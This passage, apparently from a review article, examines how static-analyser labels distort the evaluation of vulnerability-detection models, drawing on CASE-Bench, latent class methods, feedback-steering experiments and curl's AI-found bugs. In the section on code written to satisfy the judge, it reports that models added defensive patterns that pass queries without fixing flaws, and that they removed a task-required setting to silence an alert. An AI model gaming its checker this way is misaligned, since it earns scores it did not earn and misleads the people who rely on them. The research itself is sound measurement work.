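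The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate recall from the disagreements alone, and the review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* notes that experts typically advise against doing so. Still, Hawkins and colleagues caution that the resolved figure is not always further from the truth than the original one. Here the resolved figure of 91.3% is much closer to the true recall of 80% than the original 11.9% is. But the evaluator cannot tell when the resolved figure will be closer. If both tools had missed 100 vulnerabilities instead of 20, the model's true recall would be 57%, but the audit would still give 91.3%.

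Checking only the cases where two methods disagree can work when the evaluator already has good information about the older method. *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* compared an updated diagnostic model with a baseline in this way. Experts reviewed 307 of 4,302 cases, and the paper estimated that the updated model cleared 87.5% of negative cases, close to the 88.9% found in a separate validation. An evaluator could do the same with an analyser, but equally good figures for the analyser are rarely available for the code under test.

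Audits of vulnerability datasets have a related weakness, because they often check only the functions labelled vulnerable. In the example, checking all 1,080 of the analyser's positives would correct 980 false labels. The model's apparent recall would become the correct 80%. But its apparent precision would fall from 19.8% to 12.3%, further from the true 24.6%, because the audit would miss the 80 vulnerabilities that only the model flagged.

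Croft and colleagues ran into this limit when they retrained models and tested them on their hand-checked samples. With corrected labels, precision fell by 29% on Devign, 50% on Big-Vul and 80% on D2A, whose labels come from Infer. Recall did not change significantly, which they attribute to finding errors only among the "vulnerable" labels. Every function in these test samples had originally been labelled vulnerable, so no prediction could count as a false alarm under the old labels. The drops in precision therefore mostly reflect how many labels were wrong.

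*VulValidate* checked far more labels, but again only those that marked functions vulnerable. It re-scored LineVul, a trained vulnerability detector, on Big-Vul without retraining it. Precision fell from 0.907 to 0.467, but AUROC fell only from 0.965 to 0.960, probably because there were few relabelled functions compared with safe ones. These audits are good evidence that the old precision figures were too high for the labels the audits checked.

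### Estimating the errors without checking any code

Some statistical methods try to avoid expert review. They treat each function's true status as an unobserved (latent) class and infer it from how often several tools agree. Hui and Walter showed that two tests are enough if researchers apply both to two populations with different prevalences.

They compare the number of independent equations with the number of unknowns. For one set of functions, the shares in the table's four cells add up to 1, so the table supplies three independent numbers, and two sets supply six. There are also six unknowns: the recall and false-positive rate of each tool, and the prevalence in each set. The equations have two solutions, which are the same except that the vulnerable and safe classes are swapped. The researcher chooses the one in which the standard test performs better than chance.

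Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that the newer test missed 3.1% of cases. The study that supplied the sanatorium data had put the figure at 3.3%, based on 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis.

Hui and Walter's method could be applied to vulnerability detection by taking one set of functions from files with a history of security fixes and the other from ordinary files. But the method assumes that each tool's error rates are the same in both sets, and an analyser may well raise more false alarms in one kind of code than in another. It also assumes that the tools' errors are independent. Hui and Walter considered that reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but two programs that both react to `strcpy` work in related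 ways.

The method fails on the version of the example with 245 shared false alarms. Suppose we add a second set of functions with a larger share of vulnerable functions but the same error rates and overlap. The method then estimates both tools' recall correctly but puts the model's false-alarm rate at zero. It estimates that about 812 of the original 10,000 functions are vulnerable, when only 200 are, and that all 650 of the model's flags are correct, when only 160 are. These wrong estimates fit every cell of both tables exactly, so the error can't be detected from the data.

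*Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derived the formulas for three tests and concluded that the formulas have no basis when the tests' errors are not independent. More elaborate models allow for dependent errors, but the FDA warns that different models can fit the same data equally well and give very different results.

Existing applications in computing have the same difficulty. *Statistical Estimation of Malware Detection Metrics in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2018) estimates the error rates of malware detectors from their combined verdicts and assumes that the detectors err independently. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) uses the Hui-Walter method to monitor classifiers on streams of unlabelled data. Neither paper covers finding vulnerabilities in source code.

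A related technique from ecology estimates how many vulnerabilities both tools missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching fish twice and counting how many they caught both times. In the original example, an audit of all flagged functions would show that the analyser found 100 vulnerabilities and the model found 160, with 80 found by both. The estimated total is $100 \times 160 / 80 = 200$, which is correct, and nobody has to read the 8,399 functions that neither tool flagged. But if both tools tended to find the same easy bugs and had 95 in common, the estimate would be 168, and the model's recall would appear to be 95%.

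A USENIX article (2015) raised the question of whether this technique could show if vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that the technique does not work for fuzzing results, because the discoveries are not independent and it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability. Deciding whether two reports match is also a problem for analysers and language models.

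Having experts check a small share of cases may make the latent class approach reliable enough to use. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, examined how far latent class estimates depend on assumptions about shared errors. According to a summary from the NIH, they found that the data could rarely distinguish between competing assumptions, but their later work showed that the choice of assumption mattered little once researchers knew the true status of even a small percentage of cases. That percentage may need to be larger when vulnerabilities are rare. A random 5% of the 10,000 functions would contain about ten vulnerable ones, and a recall estimated directly from ten cases could easily be wrong by 25 percentage points.

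## What happens to results when the reference is changed

Despite all of these errors, the main conclusions could still hold, with the best model remaining the best when a more accurate reference replaces the analyser. Most direct tests of this use code that models write. Researchers check the same programs with an analyser and a second reference, such as a working exploit, and compare the results.

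A static analyser that misses a kind of flaw or flags a harmless pattern in generated code will make the same errors when it labels code for a detection test. A missed flaw makes the model that wrote it look safer, while a model that reports it is marked wrong. The mix of code and bugs in generated-code tests does not carry over to detection, because researchers choose the tasks to draw out particular weaknesses, much of the code is Python, and insecure programs are far more common than in ordinary software.

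### Exploits and queries on the same programs

The largest comparison uses CASE-Bench, a benchmark that Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) introduced in *A.S.E 2.0*. Its 145 tasks come from real CVEs in 51 projects and cover seven languages, and 65 concern memory safety. For each task, the team took the last vulnerable version of a project, removed the code that the security fix later changed, and had models write a replacement from a description that says what the code should do but does not mention security. In one task, from the image library libjpeg-turbo, the missing code reads the dimensions of a GIF. The original divided by zero if the width was zero, and a replacement that doesn't check for a zero width has the same flaw.

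Each program must build and pass functional tests before the team attacks it with the task's exploit, here a zero-width GIF. The exploit succeeds only if it has an observable effect, such as a sanitizer report or an action the user had no permission to take.

Yu and colleagues confirmed that all 145 exploits worked on the vulnerable version and failed on the patched one. An independent reviewer wrote a secure version of each task before seeing the official patch, and 143 of these passed the tests and resisted the exploit, so the benchmark rarely rejects a valid fix because it differs from the official patch. In a manual audit, people agreed with 95.7% of the benchmark's verdicts.

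The team then ran the same programs through CodeQL and Joern, an open-source tool that turns code into a graph and searches it. The conditions favoured the analysers, because the team ran queries for the specific weakness in each task and counted an alert only if its path crossed the rewritten code. The table covers all 28,984 programs that passed the functional tests.

| | Exploit succeeds | Exploit fails |
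|---|---|---|
| Static alert | 13,167 | 1,901 |
| No static alert | 8,778 | 5,138 |

The two references disagreed on 36.8% of the programs. Kappa compares the observed agreement with what chance would produce. Given how often each reference called a program vulnerable, random verdicts would have agreed 51% of the time. The actual agreement was 63.2%, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.632 - 0.510}{1 - 0.510} = 0.25$$

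on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The static queries had a recall of 0.60 and a precision of 0.87 when graded against the exploits. The precision is high mainly because exploits succeeded against 76% of the programs, so flagging every program would have given a precision of 0.76. The queries also flagged 27% of the programs that resisted the exploit. If exploits succeeded against only 2% of the programs, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.04.

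Some of the 1,901 alerts on programs that resisted the exploit may be correct, since a failed attack does not prove that code is safe. Yu and colleagues tried three variants of the exploit on 40 tasks and broke 7.3% of the programs that had resisted the original. If that rate held for every task, about 514 more programs would count as vulnerable. Even if the queries had flagged all of these programs, most of the 1,901 alerts would still lack a working exploit.

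The queries did better on the projects' own code, missing 17% of the original vulnerable versions and flagging 13% of the patched ones. That is a far clearer separation than Tang and colleagues found when they counted any security alert in the changed files. Checking the right lines for a specific flaw therefore helps a great deal, but evaluators can do this only if they already know about the flaw.

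These lower error rates did not hold for the models' code. The queries flagged 52% of the programs. With these error rates, the Rogan-Gladen correction would have given a prevalence of 56%, but the prevalence based on the exploits was at least 76%.

Suppose a model judged these 28,984 programs and agreed with the exploit every time. By the same counts, grading it against the static queries would give a recall of 0.87, a precision of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.71. A model that flagged every program would have an F1 of 0.68, almost as high.

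### Why the ranking changed

Yu and colleagues built CASE-Bench to compare ways of choosing context, the code from elsewhere in a project that a coding assistant shows the model. They tested 13 methods with six language models and ranked the methods by security under each reference. These rankings don't show whether changing the reference would change the order of the six models.

The rankings agreed only moderately, with a Kendall's tau-b of 0.56. Tau-b is the share of method pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, adjusted for ties. Thirteen methods make 78 pairs, so without ties, a value of 0.56 means the two rankings ordered about 17 of them differently.

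Many of the methods had similar scores, so some pairs could easily swap places in the ranking. But other changes to the analysis affected the ranking less. When the team let each method use its normal amount of context instead of a common limit, Kendall's tau-b between the old and new rankings was 0.89.

Grading with static queries favoured the methods ProCC-Multi and CodeGuarder, while grading with exploits favoured ClaudeCode-Ret and Source-sink. ProCC-Multi retrieves similar code from the project, and CodeGuarder adds security advice drawn from vulnerability databases. ClaudeCode-Ret uses the passages that the coding agent Claude Code selects. Source-sink traces untrusted input to a sensitive operation and retrieves the checks along the way.

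A rough calculation suggests two separate causes. It assumes that a method's static score is the share of its programs that pass the functional tests and raise no alert. It also assumes that, for every method, the queries clear 40% of exploitable programs and 73% of those that resist the exploit. The last column shows the resulting scores for the five methods that did best against the exploits.

| Method | Works | Works and resists the exploit | Expected to work without an alert |
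|---|---|---|---|
| Source-sink | 61.2% | 18.1% | 30.5% |
| CodeGuarder | 58.8% | 16.8% | 29.1% |
| ClaudeCode-Ret | 63.8% | 16.3% | 30.9% |
| ReACC-Hybrid | 61.9% | 15.4% | 29.8% |
| ProCC-Multi | 65.1% | 14.9% | 31.0% |

ProCC-Multi would rise from fifth place to first only because it produces the most working code and the queries flag no fault in much of it. Equal error rates are therefore not enough to preserve a ranking when the systems differ in some other way, such as how often their code works.

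The same assumption cannot explain why the queries favoured CodeGuarder, which would fall from second place to fifth. The queries must have missed flaws in its code more often than in the other methods' code. Yu and colleagues write that a purely static evaluation would favour methods whose code "merely contains defensive patterns". General security advice may well lead a model to add a check that satisfies a query but leaves the flaw in place. In a detection test, a model that treats any nearby check as proof of safety would similarly score higher because it agrees with the analyser.

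### How much an alert reveals

Running only the queries for one known weakness is a generous test of an analyser. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) instead counted any sufficiently severe alert from Semgrep or the Python analyser Bandit. They used three Python benchmarks, with security judged differently on each. SecEvalPlus runs security tests, BaxBench attacks a running web application, and for RiskyPy the team used a language model as the judge. RiskyPy includes only tasks on which an analyser had flagged a model's solution, so it suits analysers by design.

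The next table compares these results with those from CASE-Bench and from the 1,080 Python programs that Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers checked by hand. It includes only working programs, except in the hand-checked set, which had no functional test. The rows for the three benchmarks use code from DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models that Lunghi and colleagues tested.

| Programs | Analyser | Insecure programs flagged | Secure programs flagged |
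|---|---|---|---|
| CASE-Bench | CodeQL and Joern | 60% | 27% |
| Hand-checked programs | CodeQL | 34% | 11% |
| Hand-checked programs | Semgrep | 54% | 32% |
| RiskyPy | Semgrep and Bandit | 94% | 86% |
| BaxBench | Semgrep and Bandit | 32% | 36% |
| SecEvalPlus | Semgrep and Bandit | 4% | 2% |

The recall of 94% on RiskyPy is of little use because the tools also flagged 86% of the secure programs. Of the flagged programs, 47.6% were insecure, compared with 45.5% of all working programs. On BaxBench, flagged applications were slightly less likely to be exploitable than the rest. Lunghi and colleagues conclude that alerts are barely better than chance at identifying insecure code. This conclusion fits their Python benchmarks well but is too pessimistic for CASE-Bench and the hand-checked programs, where the tools flagged insecure code about 1.7 to 3 times as often as secure code.

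### Totals that hide the errors

Firouzi and Ghafari's comparison shows that a tool can get the overall rate right and still label many programs wrongly. Their reviewers judged 61% of the 1,080 programs secure, while Semgrep judged 60% secure and CodeQL 80%. Compared with the reviewers program by program, Semgrep missed about 190 vulnerable programs and wrongly flagged about 210 secure ones. Its overall rate was still close to theirs because the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out.

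Firouzi and Ghafari report that Semgrep's verdict matched the reviewers' for 65% of programs and CodeQL's for 61%. But CodeQL's recall and precision imply about 68%, which would make it the more accurate tool, even though the overall share of programs it flagged as vulnerable was much further from the reviewers' than Semgrep's was. False positives and false negatives can offset each other in that overall share, but detection tests grade each item separately, so both kinds of error affect a model's score.

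Requiring both tools to flag a program raised precision to 0.76 but lowered recall to 0.30. This matters for datasets such as *LLMVul* that label code by a vote among tools, because the vote would have missed 70% of the vulnerable programs here. The reviewers looked only for the target weakness, so some programs they called secure may have other flaws.

An older result shows a much larger gap. In *SecurityEval Dataset*, Siddiq and Santos (2022) gave 130 Python prompts to GitHub Copilot and to InCoder, an open model from Meta. They checked each program for the weakness its prompt targeted.

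| Model | CodeQL | Bandit | Manual review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 18.46% | 10.77% | 73.84% |
| InCoder | 15.38% | 9.23% | 67.69% |

The manual review found the target weakness in four times as many of Copilot's programs as CodeQL did. The gap is notable because 36 of the 130 prompts came from examples in CodeQL's own documentation. However, the dataset covers 75 types of weakness, and CodeQL may have had no rule for some of them.

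Copilot ranked below InCoder on security under all three methods, and Siddiq and Santos suggest that automated checks could be useful for comparing two techniques quickly. This is the best evidence among these studies that a poor reference can preserve a ranking, but it is weak because only two models were compared and the manual review separated them by just eight programs, a gap that chance could easily produce.

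Partly because of these rates, later researchers ran the code instead of analysing it statically. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) cite the rates in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, along with 79% recall for the detector in CyberSecEval, a benchmark from Meta. They took 380,800 programs from 32 models, in five languages including C and C++, and graded them by attacking them. They also wanted to know whether each program worked, because code that does nothing can pass a static check for every weakness.

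### Code written to satisfy the judge

The choice of reference matters most when a model has used the tool that grades it. Lunghi and colleagues tested this with several ways of feeding alerts back to a model. In their Steering method, a program runs Semgrep after each new line of code. If Semgrep raises an alert, the program deletes the code from the flagged line onwards, adds the alert to the prompt and lets the model continue. Their Comment method puts the alert in the code as a comment. FDSP, an earlier method, has the model rewrite finished code until the analyser raises no alerts. Self-Refine has the model criticise and revise its own code without an analyser.

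The table shows the share of RiskyPy tasks for which each method produced a working program with no alerts, and the share for which the judge rated its working program secure.

| | DeepSeek: no alerts | DeepSeek: judged secure | Qwen2.5-72B: no alerts | Qwen2.5-72B: judged secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 10.0% | 52.5% | 19.2% | 34.7% |
| Comment | 22.4% | 45.7% | 47.9% | 35.2% |
| Steering | 57.1% | 64.4% | 44.3% | 30.6% |
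| FDSP with Bandit | 53.9% | 66.2% | 47.0% | 30.6% |
| FDSP with Semgrep | 58.4% | 61.6% | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| Self-Refine | 26.5% | 63.5% | 18.7% | 25.6% |

When the measure was a lack of alerts, every method that used an analyser more than doubled the score of both models. Under the independent reference, three of the four made Qwen2.5-72B worse, and Comment's gain of half a point was negligible. For DeepSeek, Self-Refine, the only method that did not use an analyser, scored slightly higher than FDSP with Semgrep under the independent reference but less than half as high when measured by alerts, so measuring by alerts undervalued it.

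Lunghi and colleagues made 12 comparisons on RiskyPy across all three models, each between a method that used an analyser and a baseline without feedback. The gain in working programs without alerts was statistically significant in all 12. The independent judge confirmed a significant gain in security in only two, Steering and FDSP with Bandit on DeepSeek.

The independent judge is a language model and also makes errors. Two experts who labelled the same 50 programs agreed on 66% of them, while the judge's labels matched one expert's on 74% and the other's on 72%. Another judge could therefore reverse small differences in the table.

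BaxBench provides firmer evidence because it judges applications by attacking them. Steering cut the share of DeepSeek's applications that Semgrep flagged from 34.1% to 3.6%, but the share that worked and resisted attack fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. The cause was largely one Semgrep rule, which flags servers that accept connections on all network addresses, a setting the tasks required. Models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, although the prompt gave priority to the task, and the attacks could no longer reach the server.

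### Models that have seen the judge's output

In a detection test, a model may receive an analyser's notes before it decides whether code is vulnerable. *Trusting the Tool* measured how false notes affect that decision, using 916 pairs of vulnerable and fixed C and C++ functions and 11 model configurations from four vendors. The study used a purpose-built analyser to control which notes were true.

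For each risky operation, such as an array access, a note lists the checks that protect it and the protections it lacks. For some vulnerable functions, the researchers replaced the true warning with a false assurance. One false assurance was that line 12 checked an index before the access, when line 12 contained only `return -1;`. For some fixed functions, they added a false warning that an existing check was missing. They then compared each model's verdicts with the false notes to its verdicts with true notes about the same operations.

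Models detected up to 19 percentage points fewer vulnerable functions when false assurances replaced true notes. The drop was statistically significant for five of the 11 configurations. This comparison used at most 83 vulnerable functions per model, so the size of each drop is uncertain. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy on fixed functions, and sometimes raised it. Models told that a check was missing often looked for it and found it.

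The written answers support this explanation. DeepSeek's chat model disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When asked in a separate step to check each claim, it refuted 79% of the claims in false alarms and 76% of those in false assurances. The model could usually recognise a false assurance, but it seldom checked one without being asked. However, one model from Alibaba disputed false assurances more often than false alarms.

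Now suppose the reference came from the tool that produced the false notes. The table grades the DeepSeek chat model's answers both ways.

| | With true notes | With false notes |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions flagged | 62 of 83 | 53 of 83 |
| Apparent false-positive rate on these functions | 75% | 64% |
| Fixed functions cleared | 45 of 67 | 53 of 67 |
| Apparent recall on these functions | 33% | 21% |

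When the tool is the reference, each of the 83 vulnerable functions that the model flags counts as a false positive, because the tool labels them all safe. The tool's false assurances made the model miss nine more vulnerabilities, which improved its apparent false-positive rate. The tool labels the 67 fixed functions vulnerable, so each one that the model clears counts as a miss. The tool's false alarms made the model more accurate on these functions, which lowered its apparent recall.

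Showing a model the output of the analyser used as the reference doesn't always raise its score. Grading against that analyser rewards the model for agreeing when the analyser misses a vulnerability, and penalises it for correctly rejecting a false positive. To find out whether an analyser helps a model, an evaluator has to grade the results against something other than that analyser.

Ordinary analysers mostly report alerts and seldom state that an operation is safe. The experiment did not include an empty list of alerts, so it is unclear whether a model would treat one as an assurance. It also presented the functions without the rest of their programs. Still, some combined systems pass on guarantees, for example that a value is within bounds, and the models were most likely to accept notes of this kind without checking.

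Instructions in the prompt did not reliably solve the problem. Adding a separate step to check every note and show the model which claims were false worked better. It raised the DeepSeek chat model's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66% on new functions. The gain for a second model was half as large and could have been due to chance. Even with this step, a model's errors may overlap with the analyser's for other reasons, such as fine-tuning on VDISC.

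### New bugs in code that analysers had already checked

Another test uses real projects whose maintainers already fix every alert, so any further bugs that models find there are ones the analysers did not report. A well-documented case is curl, a data-transfer program with about 176,000 lines of C. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described frequent static analysis with no tolerance for warnings in *curl security audit* (2016). According to his post *A new breed of analyzers* (2025), by October 2025 the project was running scan-build, clang-tidy, CodeSonar, Coverity and CodeQL, and fixing everything they reported.

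People using AI tools then began to send in large numbers of reports. Stenberg told etn.se, an electronics news site, that the new tools seemed to find problems that "none of the old, established tools detect". The table shows how the maintainers judged some of the results.

| Finder | Reported | Maintainers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Joshua Rogers, mostly with ZeroPath, 2025 | More than 200 issues in a first list | About 50 bug fixes |
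| Anthropic's Mythos, May 2026 | 5 "confirmed" vulnerabilities | 1 vulnerability, 1 ordinary bug, 3 false alarms |
| Trail of Bits, June 2026 | 22 issues | 1 confirmed vulnerability, plus bugs, unclear documentation and a few false alarms |
| Aisle, about a year to October 2026 | Not given | 35 published CVEs |

The Mythos verdicts come from *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) and the Aisle count from *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026). In *Daniel's week* of June 12, 2026, Stenberg presumed that Trail of Bits, a security company, had used OpenAI's models. If we exclude that case and add CVE-2025-9086, which Google's Big Sleep team reported in August 2025, there are at least 37 confirmed vulnerabilities that curl's regular analysers had not found. People worked alongside the AI tools in several of these cases, so the results can't be credited to the models alone.

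If an evaluation had used those analysers' outstanding alerts as its reference, the reference would have contained no vulnerabilities, and all 37 finds would have counted as false alarms, as the probable SQL injection did in Snyk's benchmark.

Some of the bugs lie outside what an analyser's rules usually cover. During a transfer over TFTP, a simple file-transfer protocol, curl accepted packets from any sender instead of only from the server that first replied. Detecting this requires knowledge of how the protocol works. Other bugs were ordinary memory errors. One function returned early, without freeing a security message's memory, if the message was not four bytes long. That leak had been in the code for more than a decade.

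Stenberg thinks a major reason for the misses is that older analysers need to build the code. Users can build curl with many combinations of libraries and operating systems, and no analyser had covered them all. The newer tools read every source file without a build. The older analysers might therefore have caught some of the missed bugs if the project had scanned the right configurations.

The 37 vulnerabilities do not give a miss rate for analysers either, because nobody counted the bugs the project had already fixed after an alert.

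The maintainers' verdicts also show why a model's own confidence is a poor replacement for the analyser, since they upheld only one of the five vulnerabilities that the Mythos report called confirmed. Code can also still contain vulnerabilities after a model stops reporting them. On August 24, 2026, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026), Aisle's account of its own work, reports that the company then ran its own system and found vulnerabilities that became six CVEs. A reference made from the other two tools' results on that date would have counted all six as false alarms.
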